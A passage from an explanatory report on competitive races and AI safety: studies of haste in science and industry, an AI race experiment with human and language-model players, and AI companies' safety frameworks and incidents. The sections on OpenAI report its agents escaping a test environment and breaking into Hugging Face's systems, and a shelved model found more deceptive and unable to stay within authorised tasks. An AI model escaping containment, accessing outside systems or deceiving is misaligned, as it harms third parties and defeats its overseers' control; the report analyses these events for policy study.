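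The project's purpose had also changed, from deterring a German bomb to attacking Japan, which had no bomb. Rotblat recalls Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an American ally.

Fudenberg and Koh's model helps to explain why the American programme went on. In the model, a firm stops after its rival only if the danger of going on alone outweighs the gain. In 1944, the American government still saw a bomb as a way to end the war with Japan sooner and gain an advantage over the Soviet Union. The physicist Edward Teller had feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but calculations had shown this to be improbable, so the danger of continuing seemed small. So the United States might well have gone on even if Germany had announced its decision in 1942 and proved it.

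## What firms, scientists and experimental subjects do in races

The models predict how A and B would behave if both calculated well and cared only about their payoffs. Evidence on how real competitors behave is much scarcer. To test the models, a researcher has to find rivals working on the same thing at the same time, see what the loser did, and measure quality independently of who won.

Structural biology, in which scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, comes closest to allowing all of this. They grow crystals of a protein, fire X-rays at them, and fit a model of the atoms to the resulting pattern. They then deposit the structure in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that records when each team collected its X-ray data and when it deposited the result.

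### Haste and quality among structural biologists

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, used this archive to test a theory similar to the release example. In the theory, each team decides how long to improve its work before publishing, knowing that a rival may publish first. Important proteins attract more teams, so the theory predicts that scientists will rush the most important work and do it worst.

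Hill and Stein measured a protein's appeal by predicting how often other scientists would cite its structure within three years. They used only facts known before the work began, such as the protein's type, its source organism and the number of earlier papers about it. These predictions explain about 18 percent of the variation in citation rank. They measured quality by combining three technical scores, including how much detail the X-ray data show and how well the model fits data the team had set aside.

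Hill and Stein studied 16,215 first-time protein structures from university and industry teams, comparing proteins at the 90th percentile of appeal with those at the 10th. About 6 percent of the unappealing proteins ended in a late race between teams, and the share was 3.8 percentage points higher for appealing ones. Teams finished the appealing proteins about two and a half months (11 percent) sooner, but their structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. Appealing proteins also had lower-quality structures when Hill and Stein compared projects by the same senior scientist, so careless scientists choosing appealing proteins cannot explain the whole difference.

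To test whether appealing proteins are harder to solve, Hill and Stein adjusted for protein size, which strongly predicts difficulty. The quality difference shrank by only about a tenth. As a further check, they looked at structural-genomics groups, consortia that aim to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups have less reason to fear coming second because they publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures, compared with more than four-fifths for other teams.

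Both kinds of team did work of similar quality on unappealing proteins. On appealing ones, the ordinary teams hurried and the quality of their work dropped sharply, while the structural-genomics groups took slightly longer and their quality dropped much less. The difference between the two trends suggests that competition shortens projects by more than four months, or 20 percent, and lowers their quality by 0.4 standard deviations.

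The comparison is imperfect because the consortia tend to work on smaller and less studied proteins. The quality of their work also fell somewhat for more appealing proteins, perhaps because they care a little about priority too. If so, 0.4 is an underestimate. The archive does not record how long teams spent growing crystals, which can be the slowest step.

Hill and Stein therefore added an experiment in which they asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project and told each one, at random, that a rival was either very likely or very unlikely to be doing the same work. Those with a likely rival expected to finish in 11 months, and the others in 17. Yet those who expected to finish sooner scored only 3.4 percent lower on a list of planned checks. Scientists may underestimate how much haste harms their work, or prefer not to admit it. In a wider survey of 8,237 researchers, competition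 shortened the planned work in every field, though fewer than one in ten of those invited replied.

Some of the lost quality matters for drug design, where about 35 percent of the ordinary teams' structures miss one common threshold for use and 45 percent miss another. Later teams eventually make up about three-quarters of the loss, but they usually have to repeat the whole experiment, which typically costs $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971.

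Competition clearly makes these scientists hurry, but far less than it hurried A and B in the release example, where having a rival moved the first release from month 33 to month 8. Two possible reasons are that most protein teams have no close rival and that second place is worth more to them than 10.

### What the runner-up receives

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured the two prizes directly. They found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017 in which separate teams had deposited the same structure before any of them made it public. The losing papers received 21 percent fewer citations than the winning papers, or 44 percent of the pair's total. They were also nearly 20 percent less likely to appear in a top-ten journal. Hill and Stein conclude that credit is far from winner-take-all.

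Scientists think their races are much closer to winner-take-all than they are. In a survey of 822 structural biologists, the average respondent expected a losing paper to receive 59 percent fewer citations than the winning paper. They also put the chance of losing a race between submission and publication at 27 percent, when it was about 3 percent. Hill told Kellogg Insight (2025) that scientists "think that the costs are catastrophic when they're probably not".

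This mistake alone could start a race. If the first prize is 100 and the second is 79, the crash programme from the original example adds 10.5 to A's expected prize and is not worth its cost of 20. If A believes the second prize is 41, the programme seems to add 29.5, so A hurries. An analyst predicting how hard a developer will race should therefore consider what the developer thinks second place is worth, as well as what it is really worth.

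The 21 percent figure leaves out some of what losers give up. Scientists on losing teams also received 20 percent fewer citations for their later work, and novices received 34 percent fewer. The main sample also includes only teams that had finished before the winner's result came out. Top journals rarely, if ever, accepted a paper from a team that had lost the race before submitting it. Teams that lost after collecting their data but before depositing a structure took 1.4 years longer to deposit one than teams that lost later. Many used the time to broaden the project or to build on the winner's result.

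The prize also depends on how well known the winner is. A well-known laboratory that beat a little-known one received 65 percent of the citations, while a little-known laboratory that beat a well-known one received only 46 percent, less than its rival.

### Rivalry between firms

Studies of companies give less support to the idea that rivals respond to each other. Cockburn and Henderson (1994), in *Racing To Invest?*, obtained internal data on individual research programmes from ten major drug companies. If the companies were racing, each should have changed its spending on a line of research in response to what its rivals were doing. Cockburn and Henderson found little of this behaviour.

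Drug research may be a weak test because several separately patented drugs for the same disease can all make money. The sample also contains only large, established companies, so it cannot show whether newcomers race harder, as Reinganum's model predicts. Four pharmaceutical companies helped fund Cockburn and Henderson's work, though that alone does not make the result wrong.

Lerner (1997), in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, studied makers of computer disk drives in the 1970s and 1980s and found that firms behind the leader were more likely to innovate. In the two-stage race between A and B, by contrast, the leader worked harder and the follower slowed down. Lerner's result fits better with the replacement effect, since the leader had more existing sales to lose. There may also be a simpler cause, since a follower can improve its product by copying what the leader has already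 shown to work, without any strategic motive. Disk drives also went through many generations, so a firm that lost one round could try again in the next.

Hospitals' purchases of MRI scanners offer a test of the timing models. A hospital that buys a scanner early pays a high price but can attract patients from its neighbours. In *The Timing of New Technology Adoption: The Case of MRI*, Schmidt-Dengler (2006) estimated a timing game from the dates on which American hospitals adopted the scanners. Competition led them to adopt earlier than would have been best for them jointly. Most of this effect came from hospitals' wish to win patients from each other, which would exist even if every hospital committed to its date in advance. Preemption explained a smaller part, whereas in the earlier adoption example it brought the first date forward from month 40 to month 17. The main weakness is that nobody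 can observe when the hospitals would have bought scanners without rivals, so those dates come from the model.

### An AI race played for money

An experiment lets researchers change the danger and see how competitors respond, which none of these studies allowed. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired volunteers online and asked each to run a company in a technology race.

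In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points each round, 2.4 against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

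Only the winner then faced a possible setback, which would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. A winner who had always chosen Unsafe faced the maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group, and one who had chosen Unsafe half the time faced half that risk.

The rules make a small risk very tempting. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the maximum risk is 90 percent. Two players who always choose Safe get 59 each. If one of them chooses Unsafe just once, that player wins the whole prize with a 10 percent risk of a setback, and their expected payoff rises to about 99. The same temptation to get slightly ahead led A and B to undercut each other in earlier examples.

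Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main predictions, and neither came true. Players did not choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 percent instead of 60, and their willingness to take risks in a separate gamble did not predict their choices in the race. After seeing how players behaved, the researchers added the 10 percent group, which chose Unsafe more often than the other two. From the second round on, the share of Unsafe choices was 64 percent in that group and 56 percent in each of the others.

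The finding in the paper's title comes from a later, exploratory analysis of 338 players. After both players chose Safe in a round, each step of lead lowered a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26 percent, so players who were behind took more risk. But this result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). After a round in which a player chose Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimate had the opposite sign. Overall, winners chose Unsafe more often than losers, which is unsurprising since Unsafe is faster.

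The rival's last move was a better predictor of unsafe play. For a player who had just chosen Safe in a level race, a rival's Unsafe choice raised the odds of choosing Unsafe in the next round by about 90 percent. The increase shrinks to about a third, and narrowly misses statistical significance, in an analysis that accounts for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. The experiment therefore offers some evidence that unsafe play spreads between rivals, and weaker evidence that falling behind causes it. It cannot show how much danger competition adds, because every player had a rival.

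### The evolutionary model

To explain these choices, Fernández Domingos and Han used evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread when people copy whatever pays well. Their model has four strategies:

- **Always Safe** and **Always Unsafe** never change.
- **Conditionally Safe** starts with Safe and then copies the rival's last move.
- **Conditionally Antisocial Safe** starts with Unsafe and then copies the rival's last move.

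From time to time, one player compares its average payoff with another's. If the other earns d more, the player adopts the other's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−βd)).

The number β measures how strongly success attracts imitators. When d is 10, a player almost certainly switches if β is 2, but has only a 52 percent chance of switching if β is 0.01. Players also occasionally pick a strategy at random, so none of the four disappears for good.

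The next table gives expected payoffs in a race of exactly nine rounds and shows why the level of risk matters.

| Maximum risk | Both Conditionally Safe | Always Unsafe, against Conditionally Safe | Conditionally Safe, against Always Unsafe | Both Always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 59 | 107 | 17 | 61 |
| **60%** | 59 | 47 | 17 | 27 |
| **90%** | 59 | 12 | 17 | 7 |

At 10 percent, Always Unsafe earns more against either opponent, so it spreads. At 90 percent, Conditionally Safe earns more against either. When it meets Always Unsafe, it plays Safe once and then copies its rival, finishing half a step behind, so it loses the prize but avoids the setback. At 60 percent, each of these two strategies does better against its own kind, but Conditionally Antisocial Safe can break into a careful population by taking the first half-step and then alternating with its rival.

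With strong imitation, the model predicts that players will choose Unsafe 99 percent of the time at the lowest risk, 98 percent at the middle one and 2 percent at the highest, according to *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026). Real players' choices changed far less sharply. To fit those choices, Fernández Domingos and Han had to set β at 0.01 and let players switch at random 5 percent of the time. With so much noise, success hardly affects what people copy. If all four strategies were equally common, about half of all choices would be Unsafe, which is close to what the players did. The fit is therefore only weak evidence that people reason the way the model assumes.

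### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues had language models play the same game against copies of themselves. The table shows how often some of them chose Unsafe.

| Maximum risk | Evolutionary prediction | Human players | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5.4-nano | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 99% | 64% | 12% | 58% | 100% |
| **60%** | 98% | 56% | 15% | 50% | 72% |
| **90%** | 2% | 56% | 15% | 57% | 54% |

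GPT-5-nano was cautious whatever the risk, while Gemini 3 Flash became more cautious as the risk grew. Claude Opus 5, which is not in the table, chose Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. Pham and colleagues also sorted the first five rounds of each race into eleven common patterns. Human players showed all eleven, but nearly all of Claude Opus 5's and Claude Sonnet 5's games followed two of them. A model may therefore match the human average but play differently from people.

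The models' choices depended heavily on how the researchers described the player. Giving a model the most risk-seeking personality instead of the most cautious one raised its share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. The effect of falling behind varied by model and personality. In races with three to five players and no assigned personality, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33 percent of the time when last and 20 percent when leading. With a risk-seeking personality, it took more risk when leading than when last. Position made little difference to GPT-5.4-nano's choices.

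It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time. The models in the table may have done better, but the study did not test them in the same way. The results show that wording can change a language model's choices in such a game, but the results are a poor basis for predicting what an AI company's managers would do.

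### From these races to a shared disaster

The best-supported prediction is that people stop improving their work sooner when they fear coming second. Structural biologists did this, and scientists in many other fields said they would. There is little support for the more extreme prediction that rivals keep moving earlier until going first is worth no more than going second. The hospitals' preemption was modest, and the protein teams that published first still gained from it. Evidence from the disk drive industry goes against the claim that the leader tries hardest, and the AI race experiment is inconclusive on this point.

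Players became more cautious when the maximum risk rose from 10 to 60 percent, but not when it rose from 60 to 90 percent. Developers may therefore not adjust smoothly to each new estimate of the risk.

None of these settings includes a disaster that would harm everyone. Another team can redo a poor protein experiment, and a drug company that loses a race can start another project. Even in the AI race experiment, a setback ruined only the winner.

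That last rule made it worthwhile to let a reckless rival win. At a maximum risk of 90 percent, the best reply to an Always Unsafe rival was to finish just behind it, which was worth 17, while matching it from the start was worth only 7. If one setback, at the winner's level of risk, had instead wiped out both players' earnings, finishing just behind would have been worth less than 2, and matching the rival would still have been worth 7. Two Conditionally Safe players would still have got 59 each, so restraint would have remained an equilibrium. But players facing a shared disaster might copy a reckless rival more readily than the volunteers did.

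## What AI developers say and do under competition

The heads of AI companies say that their race could end in a disaster for everyone, so their statements and decisions bear more directly on the shared-disaster models than any experiment so far. They are also harder to interpret, because executives speak to investors, customers, regulators and staff as well as rivals. A decision that looks like a response to competition may also have a simpler cause, such as cost or a faulty product.

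### The Davos statements

In January 2026 Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, spoke together at Davos. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, Hassabis said a "slightly slower pace" might help society prepare for AGI, but would require coordination. Amodei wished for the same. When the moderator told him that he could just slow down, he answered that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that an agreement with them would be very hard to enforce. Fudenberg and Koh quote another exchange from the meeting, in which Hassabis was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He replied "I think so", and Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world.

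These remarks suggest a coordination game, in which each side wants to stop if the other does, but they also fit a prisoner's dilemma. In the RAND model, any shared loss, c, makes both countries prefer joint restraint to a race. If c is 10, A can sincerely praise a joint slowdown and still accelerate once B has slowed, because accelerating raises its payoff from 55 to 63. If c is 30, accelerating alone would bring A only 43, so it would slow down too. An observer can't tell the two games apart without knowing what A would do after B had stopped. Hassabis came close to answering that question, though he gave up nothing by doing so.

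Amodei described one game with China and another between companies. He doubted that anyone could enforce a deal with China, but was "very confident" that he and Hassabis could work something out. He therefore wanted the United States to stop selling advanced chips to China, which would leave the contest to companies like theirs. The RAND rule shows why China's presence matters. Suppose A is 90 percent sure that the other company would hold back but only 30 percent sure that China would. If one accelerating developer creates the whole danger and the gain from accelerating stays at 18, A should hold back only if c is above 67, compared with 20 if China were not in the race.

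Commercial interest could also explain these statements. A ban on chip sales would weaken Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and a joint slowdown can be profitable even if the technology is harmless. In the effort calculation, which includes no disaster, A and B raised their joint value from 67 to 72 by slowing down together. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the big AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. A company that mainly fears a disaster should accept limits that outsiders set and check, even on systems it uses only internally, while one that mainly wants less competition would rather agree on terms privately with its current rivals.

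Employees have described the same pressure. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of several companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and country is under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow". They asked the US government to support an international effort to find ways to pace AI development. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly because the statement helps create common knowledge that coordination may be needed. In the RAND model, restraint depends on such knowledge.

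### Safety promises that depend on rivals

The leading developers publish safety frameworks that describe the safeguards they intend to have in place before training or releasing dangerous models. Some of these promises now depend on what competitors do.

Anthropic says that until February 2026 it was committed to reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable level whether or not other developers did the same. It then rewrote its framework. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, Anthropic separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. An appendix lists what it promises in three situations.

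| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay its work? |
|---|---|---|
| **It has a clear lead** | To make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
| **All close competitors have strong safeguards** | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it has done so |
| **One competitor has a better safeguard that would cost Anthropic no more** | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

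The first two promises apply only to "highly capable" models. Anthropic defines these as models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that plausibly help double the pace of AI progress.

Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this has not happened yet. Semafor quotes an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

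The table has no row for a close race against a careless rival. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations too, but it does not promise to. Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts a gap here, because in the model a leader gives up more safety as its rival gets closer.

A conditional promise can still restrain a rival better than an unconditional one. If A keeps the baseline pace whatever B does, B can get 73 − c by accelerating, which is more than the 55 it gets from restraint whenever c is below 18. If A matches B's pace, B gets 55 from restraint and 55 − c from accelerating, so restraint is better for any positive c. This works only if A can see what B is doing and B expects A to respond. Anthropic requires "strong evidence" about all its close competitors before the second promise applies, and such evidence may be slow to arrive, as the Allies found with the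 German bomb programme.

Under its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, OpenAI does not release a model with "High" capabilities until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and for "Critical" capabilities it also requires safeguards during development. But if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI says it "may adjust" these requirements, which would allow it to loosen its own safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared.

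Whether OpenAI could meet its own conditions depends on the kind of danger. If one developer has released a model that helps criminals make a weapon, a similar model from another developer may add little risk, because criminals can already use the first. But the risk of the second model causing an accident adds to the risk from the first.

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), so the wording may soon change. OpenAI was still using the framework's thresholds on 1 September.

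Google DeepMind made a similar reservation in the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, which it has since revised. The company wrote that its adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, because the safeguards would protect society only if all the relevant developers had them.

Such clauses may have reasons other than competition. Looser promises cost less to keep, and they give critics and regulators less to hold a company to. Anthropic also says fixed lists of controls proved too rigid for future systems that nobody can yet describe. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, notes that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause but did not lower any existing safeguard, which is evidence against simple cost-cutting. A better test will come when Anthropic has a highly capable model and either a clear lead or careful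 rivals. Anthropic should then delay as promised if competition was the real reason for the change, but it will probably conclude that the conditions for delay have not been met if the reason was cost.

### Haste and restraint at OpenAI

By August 2026, OpenAI's AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 29 September, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (recounted in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). OpenAI presented a range of more autonomous products the same day.

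Yet after the break-in OpenAI also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company had introduced new monitoring that adds about 20 percent to its computing costs. If computing power is what limits progress, ten months of work would take twelve with the monitoring, and an equally advanced rival that skipped it would finish two months earlier.

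Pausing alone is a poor move in the RAND model. In a post of 30 November, OpenAI likewise said that its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that a laboratory holding back alone can fall behind, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The company called for shared capability thresholds that no developer would cross without adequate safeguards, but did not say where the first threshold should be.

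OpenAI may have paused because it judged its own systems dangerous enough to justify a pause whatever its rivals did. But a company whose software has just attacked another business also has legal and commercial reasons to stop and repair its controls. A pause that outlasted the repairs, or one that no public incident had prompted, would be better evidence of concern about a shared disaster. A responding pause by other laboratories would also be informative. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that sees its rival stop also stops if the danger is high enough, although stopping is permanent in the model and OpenAI's pause was temporary.

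The release decisions are just as ambiguous. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra was its first to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and needed stronger safeguards. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later. OpenAI may have rushed the release, or the safeguards may have been ready.

OpenAI had planned to release the model's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but on 28 September Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that the company had shelved it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, OpenAI says that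 stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

Read strictly, preemption theory predicts that OpenAI would release the model on time, since a rival might otherwise get ahead. OpenAI's decision to delay is only weak evidence against that reading, because it probably lost little by waiting. It already had GPT-6 Astra on the market, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. If a lead earns a developer an extra 3 units a month, a one-month delay costs it about 3. If that delay also lowers the risk of a disaster that would cost the developer 500 by one percentage point, it saves 5 in expected losses, so even a selfish developer should wait.

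Concern for product quality could explain OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra equally well. Business customers do not want a model that deceives them or does things they have not authorised. OpenAI also had reason to avoid another incident while governments were watching. A harder test would be whether it held back a model whose danger customers could not notice, just after a rival had launched something better. It also matters whether OpenAI kept using GPT-6.1 Astra in its own research. Holding back a release protects the public from some dangers, but it does not slow the internal race if the company is already using the model to build the next one.

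The evidence from fundraising is similarly mixed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company would put off selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". Basu notes that it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time. Delaying the sale may protect OpenAI from shareholders who want faster growth, but the company can still spend as much on racing if private investors supply the money instead.

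### Resignations, dismissals and warnings

On 8 September the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving to avoid contributing to a race between Anthropic and OpenAI. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, supported Coxon's account of the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

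Two days earlier OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary (*OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*, Digital Market Reports, 2026).

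A resignation is weak evidence about how dangerous a company is. Coxon and Hubinger both thought the danger was grave, yet one left and the other stayed. The models are consistent with either choice. An employee may stay to keep a more careful company ahead of a worse rival, but has little reason to if they think every competitor is reckless. People also leave over disputes with managers or for better offers. The most useful testimony would be specific and easy to check, such as an account of a manager who shortened a test because a competitor was about to release a model.

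People who stay at AI companies can have other motives for giving warnings too. Saying that a technology is extremely dangerous also advertises how capable it is, and a company may gain a reputation for responsibility without changing what it does. Curi and colleagues quote Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, who says that technology companies have long said one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. Comparing a company's warnings with the laws it supports or opposes is therefore a better test of sincerity than comparing one warning with another.

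On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust" in handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety, the Associated Press (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. Korbak recalled being told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

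A company in a close race has a motive to suppress information that could lead others to slow it down. But any company may dismiss staff for breaking its confidentiality rules. To tell which happened here, an investigator would need to know exactly what the researchers disclosed and whether OpenAI had punished similar disclosures on subjects less awkward for the company.

The dispute also matters to rivals, because they can respond to restraint only if somebody can confirm it. In November OpenAI let METR and three other organisations begin assessing its safeguards from inside the company. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the arrangement includes rules for discussions with employees, resolving disputes and publishing results. The arrangement will be more convincing if the assessors publish a finding that OpenAI would have preferred to keep private.

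### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that it asks of companies developing the most advanced models:

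- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord says laws may eventually make sense but creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

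None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI. Preemption theory predicts that rivals will readily sign such an agreement, because it imposes the same requirements on each and leaves their relative positions unchanged. They would likely be much less willing to accept a limit that froze one company's lead or let an outsider catch up. But companies would also have reason to sign if they wanted to avoid regulation, or to repair their reputations after several had disclosed that their models had reached outside systems without permission. A company that signed to reduce the danger would likely support turning the accord into law and maintain its auditors' standards when a competitor is about to overtake it, while one that signed to avoid regulation would likely oppose such a law.

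No Chinese developer signed, and the US government has shown little interest in a joint arrangement. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said three weeks earlier that America could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause", and that if China pulled ahead, "nothing else matters". In early October, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that the president had turned down cooperation despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping.

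Bessent's argument assumes that the prize is almost winner-take-all and that the rival is certain to go ahead. Under those assumptions, A should always accelerate. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) dispute the second assumption. They argue that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to learn from and worse methods to steal. If they are right, A gives up less of its lead by slowing down than Bessent assumes. How much less depends on how far Chinese progress relies on copying.

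The government may have other reasons to reject limits, including its general opposition to AI regulation and Trump's wish to make American dominance in AI part of his legacy. If fear of China were the main reason, the government should want to find out whether China would accept a pause that both sides could verify, since that would remove the need to race. If it refused to talk because it thought no such pause could be verified, it should still welcome research on verification, which the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked it to support.

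## How to choose measures that weaken the incentive to go first

Competition creates haste in several ways, and a measure that addresses one may not affect the others. For example, a larger second prize narrows the gap between first and second place but does not make developers pay for harm to others, which would take a separate measure such as a penalty for accidents. Choosing a measure therefore starts with estimating how much each cause contributes to the haste.

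### How much each cause contributes

Gan estimates how much safer a month's delay must make the world before one of three competing AI laboratories would accept it. The delay reduces what a laboratory stands to gain by 0.25 percent because the reward comes later, and by another 2.5 percent because a rival becomes more likely to win. But each laboratory creates only a third of the hazard, so waiting alone removes only a third as much as a joint delay would. A laboratory will therefore wait only if a month's joint delay would lower the total hazard by at least three times 2.75, or about 8.3 points. A point is 0.01 of hazard added up over the whole race.

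| Reason to hurry | Points per month if racing carries a 75% risk | Points per month if it carries a 25% risk |
|---|---|---|
| **The reward comes later** | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| **Each ignores the harm to the others** | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| **Contest for the prize** | 7.5 | 1.0 |
| **Total** | 8.3 | 1.7 |

Under a common rule, only the first row remains, because all three laboratories wait together and none falls behind. In the 75 percent case, the most dangerous period of development takes 69 months instead of 18. The risk of catastrophe falls to about 6 percent, or to 4 percent if every laboratory also devotes a quarter of its computing power to safety.

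The contest's 7.5 points are based on an assumption, not a measurement: Gan assumes that racing laboratories put half their computing power into capability research, then sets the contest's strength to match. If prestige or curiosity drives part of that speed, the contest accounts for less. The result is still useful for ranking measures. If a month's head start improved a laboratory's odds only half as much, the risk would fall from 75 to 49 percent. That is slightly more than the reduction if every racing laboratory devoted five times the share of its computing power to safety.

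The White House Accord calls for controls and audits but lets each company set its own speed, so in Gan's model it does not slow the race. It could still reduce the danger at a given speed. But if audits made safety research 25 percent more productive, the laboratories would respond by raising the share of computing power for capability research from 50 to 61 percent, and the risk would fall to 66 percent instead of the 63 percent possible at their old speed. Turning the accord into law would make the audits compulsory but would not change this response. The model does not cover how well the audits would work. Independent auditors could still prove valuable later, since several of the measures below need them.

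### Sharing the prize

Tan calculates how much of the prize the follower must receive before competition stops causing a premature launch. As before, somebody launches once the value of a safe technology reaches I/((1 − 2S)π), where I is the launch cost, S the follower's share and π the chance that a launch is safe. If the two decided together and counted the loss of D that a disaster would cause each of them, they would wait until the value reached (I + 2(1 − π)D)/π. Setting the two thresholds equal gives

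I = (1 − 2S)(I + 2(1 − π)D),

and solving for S gives the share that closes the gap:

S* = (1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D).

With a launch cost of 40, a 20 percent risk of disaster and a disaster cost of 500, the share the follower needs, S*, is 100/240, or 42 percent. The developers would have to split the 110 into about 64 and 46 instead of 100 and 10. If a disaster cost 5,000, the follower would need 49 percent.

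If the follower's share is 50 percent, nobody wants to lead, because the leader pays for the launch and the follower gets just as much without paying. Tan regards some excess delay as a useful buffer because postponed benefits, unlike extinction, can be recovered from. But under an equal split, each developer would wait for the other even when the technology was safe and valuable. Equal prizes also encourage free-riding on research, as they did in the effort calculation. If nobody knows D, a follower's share somewhat below half is safer than an equal split.

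One way to share is a *windfall clause*, a promise to give away part of any extremely large profits from AI. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed it in 2020, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds it to Armstrong and colleagues' race model. Suppose again that A is 1.2 months ahead and a disaster gives each developer a payoff of −500, so A runs a 20 percent risk of disaster. Suppose also that each developer values having the whole prize donated at 10, the same as coming second. If both pledge 23 percent, a safe winner's payoff falls from 100 to about 80, just enough that B no longer gains by overtaking a fully safe A. A's expected payoff rises from −20 to about 80, and B's from −92 to 10.

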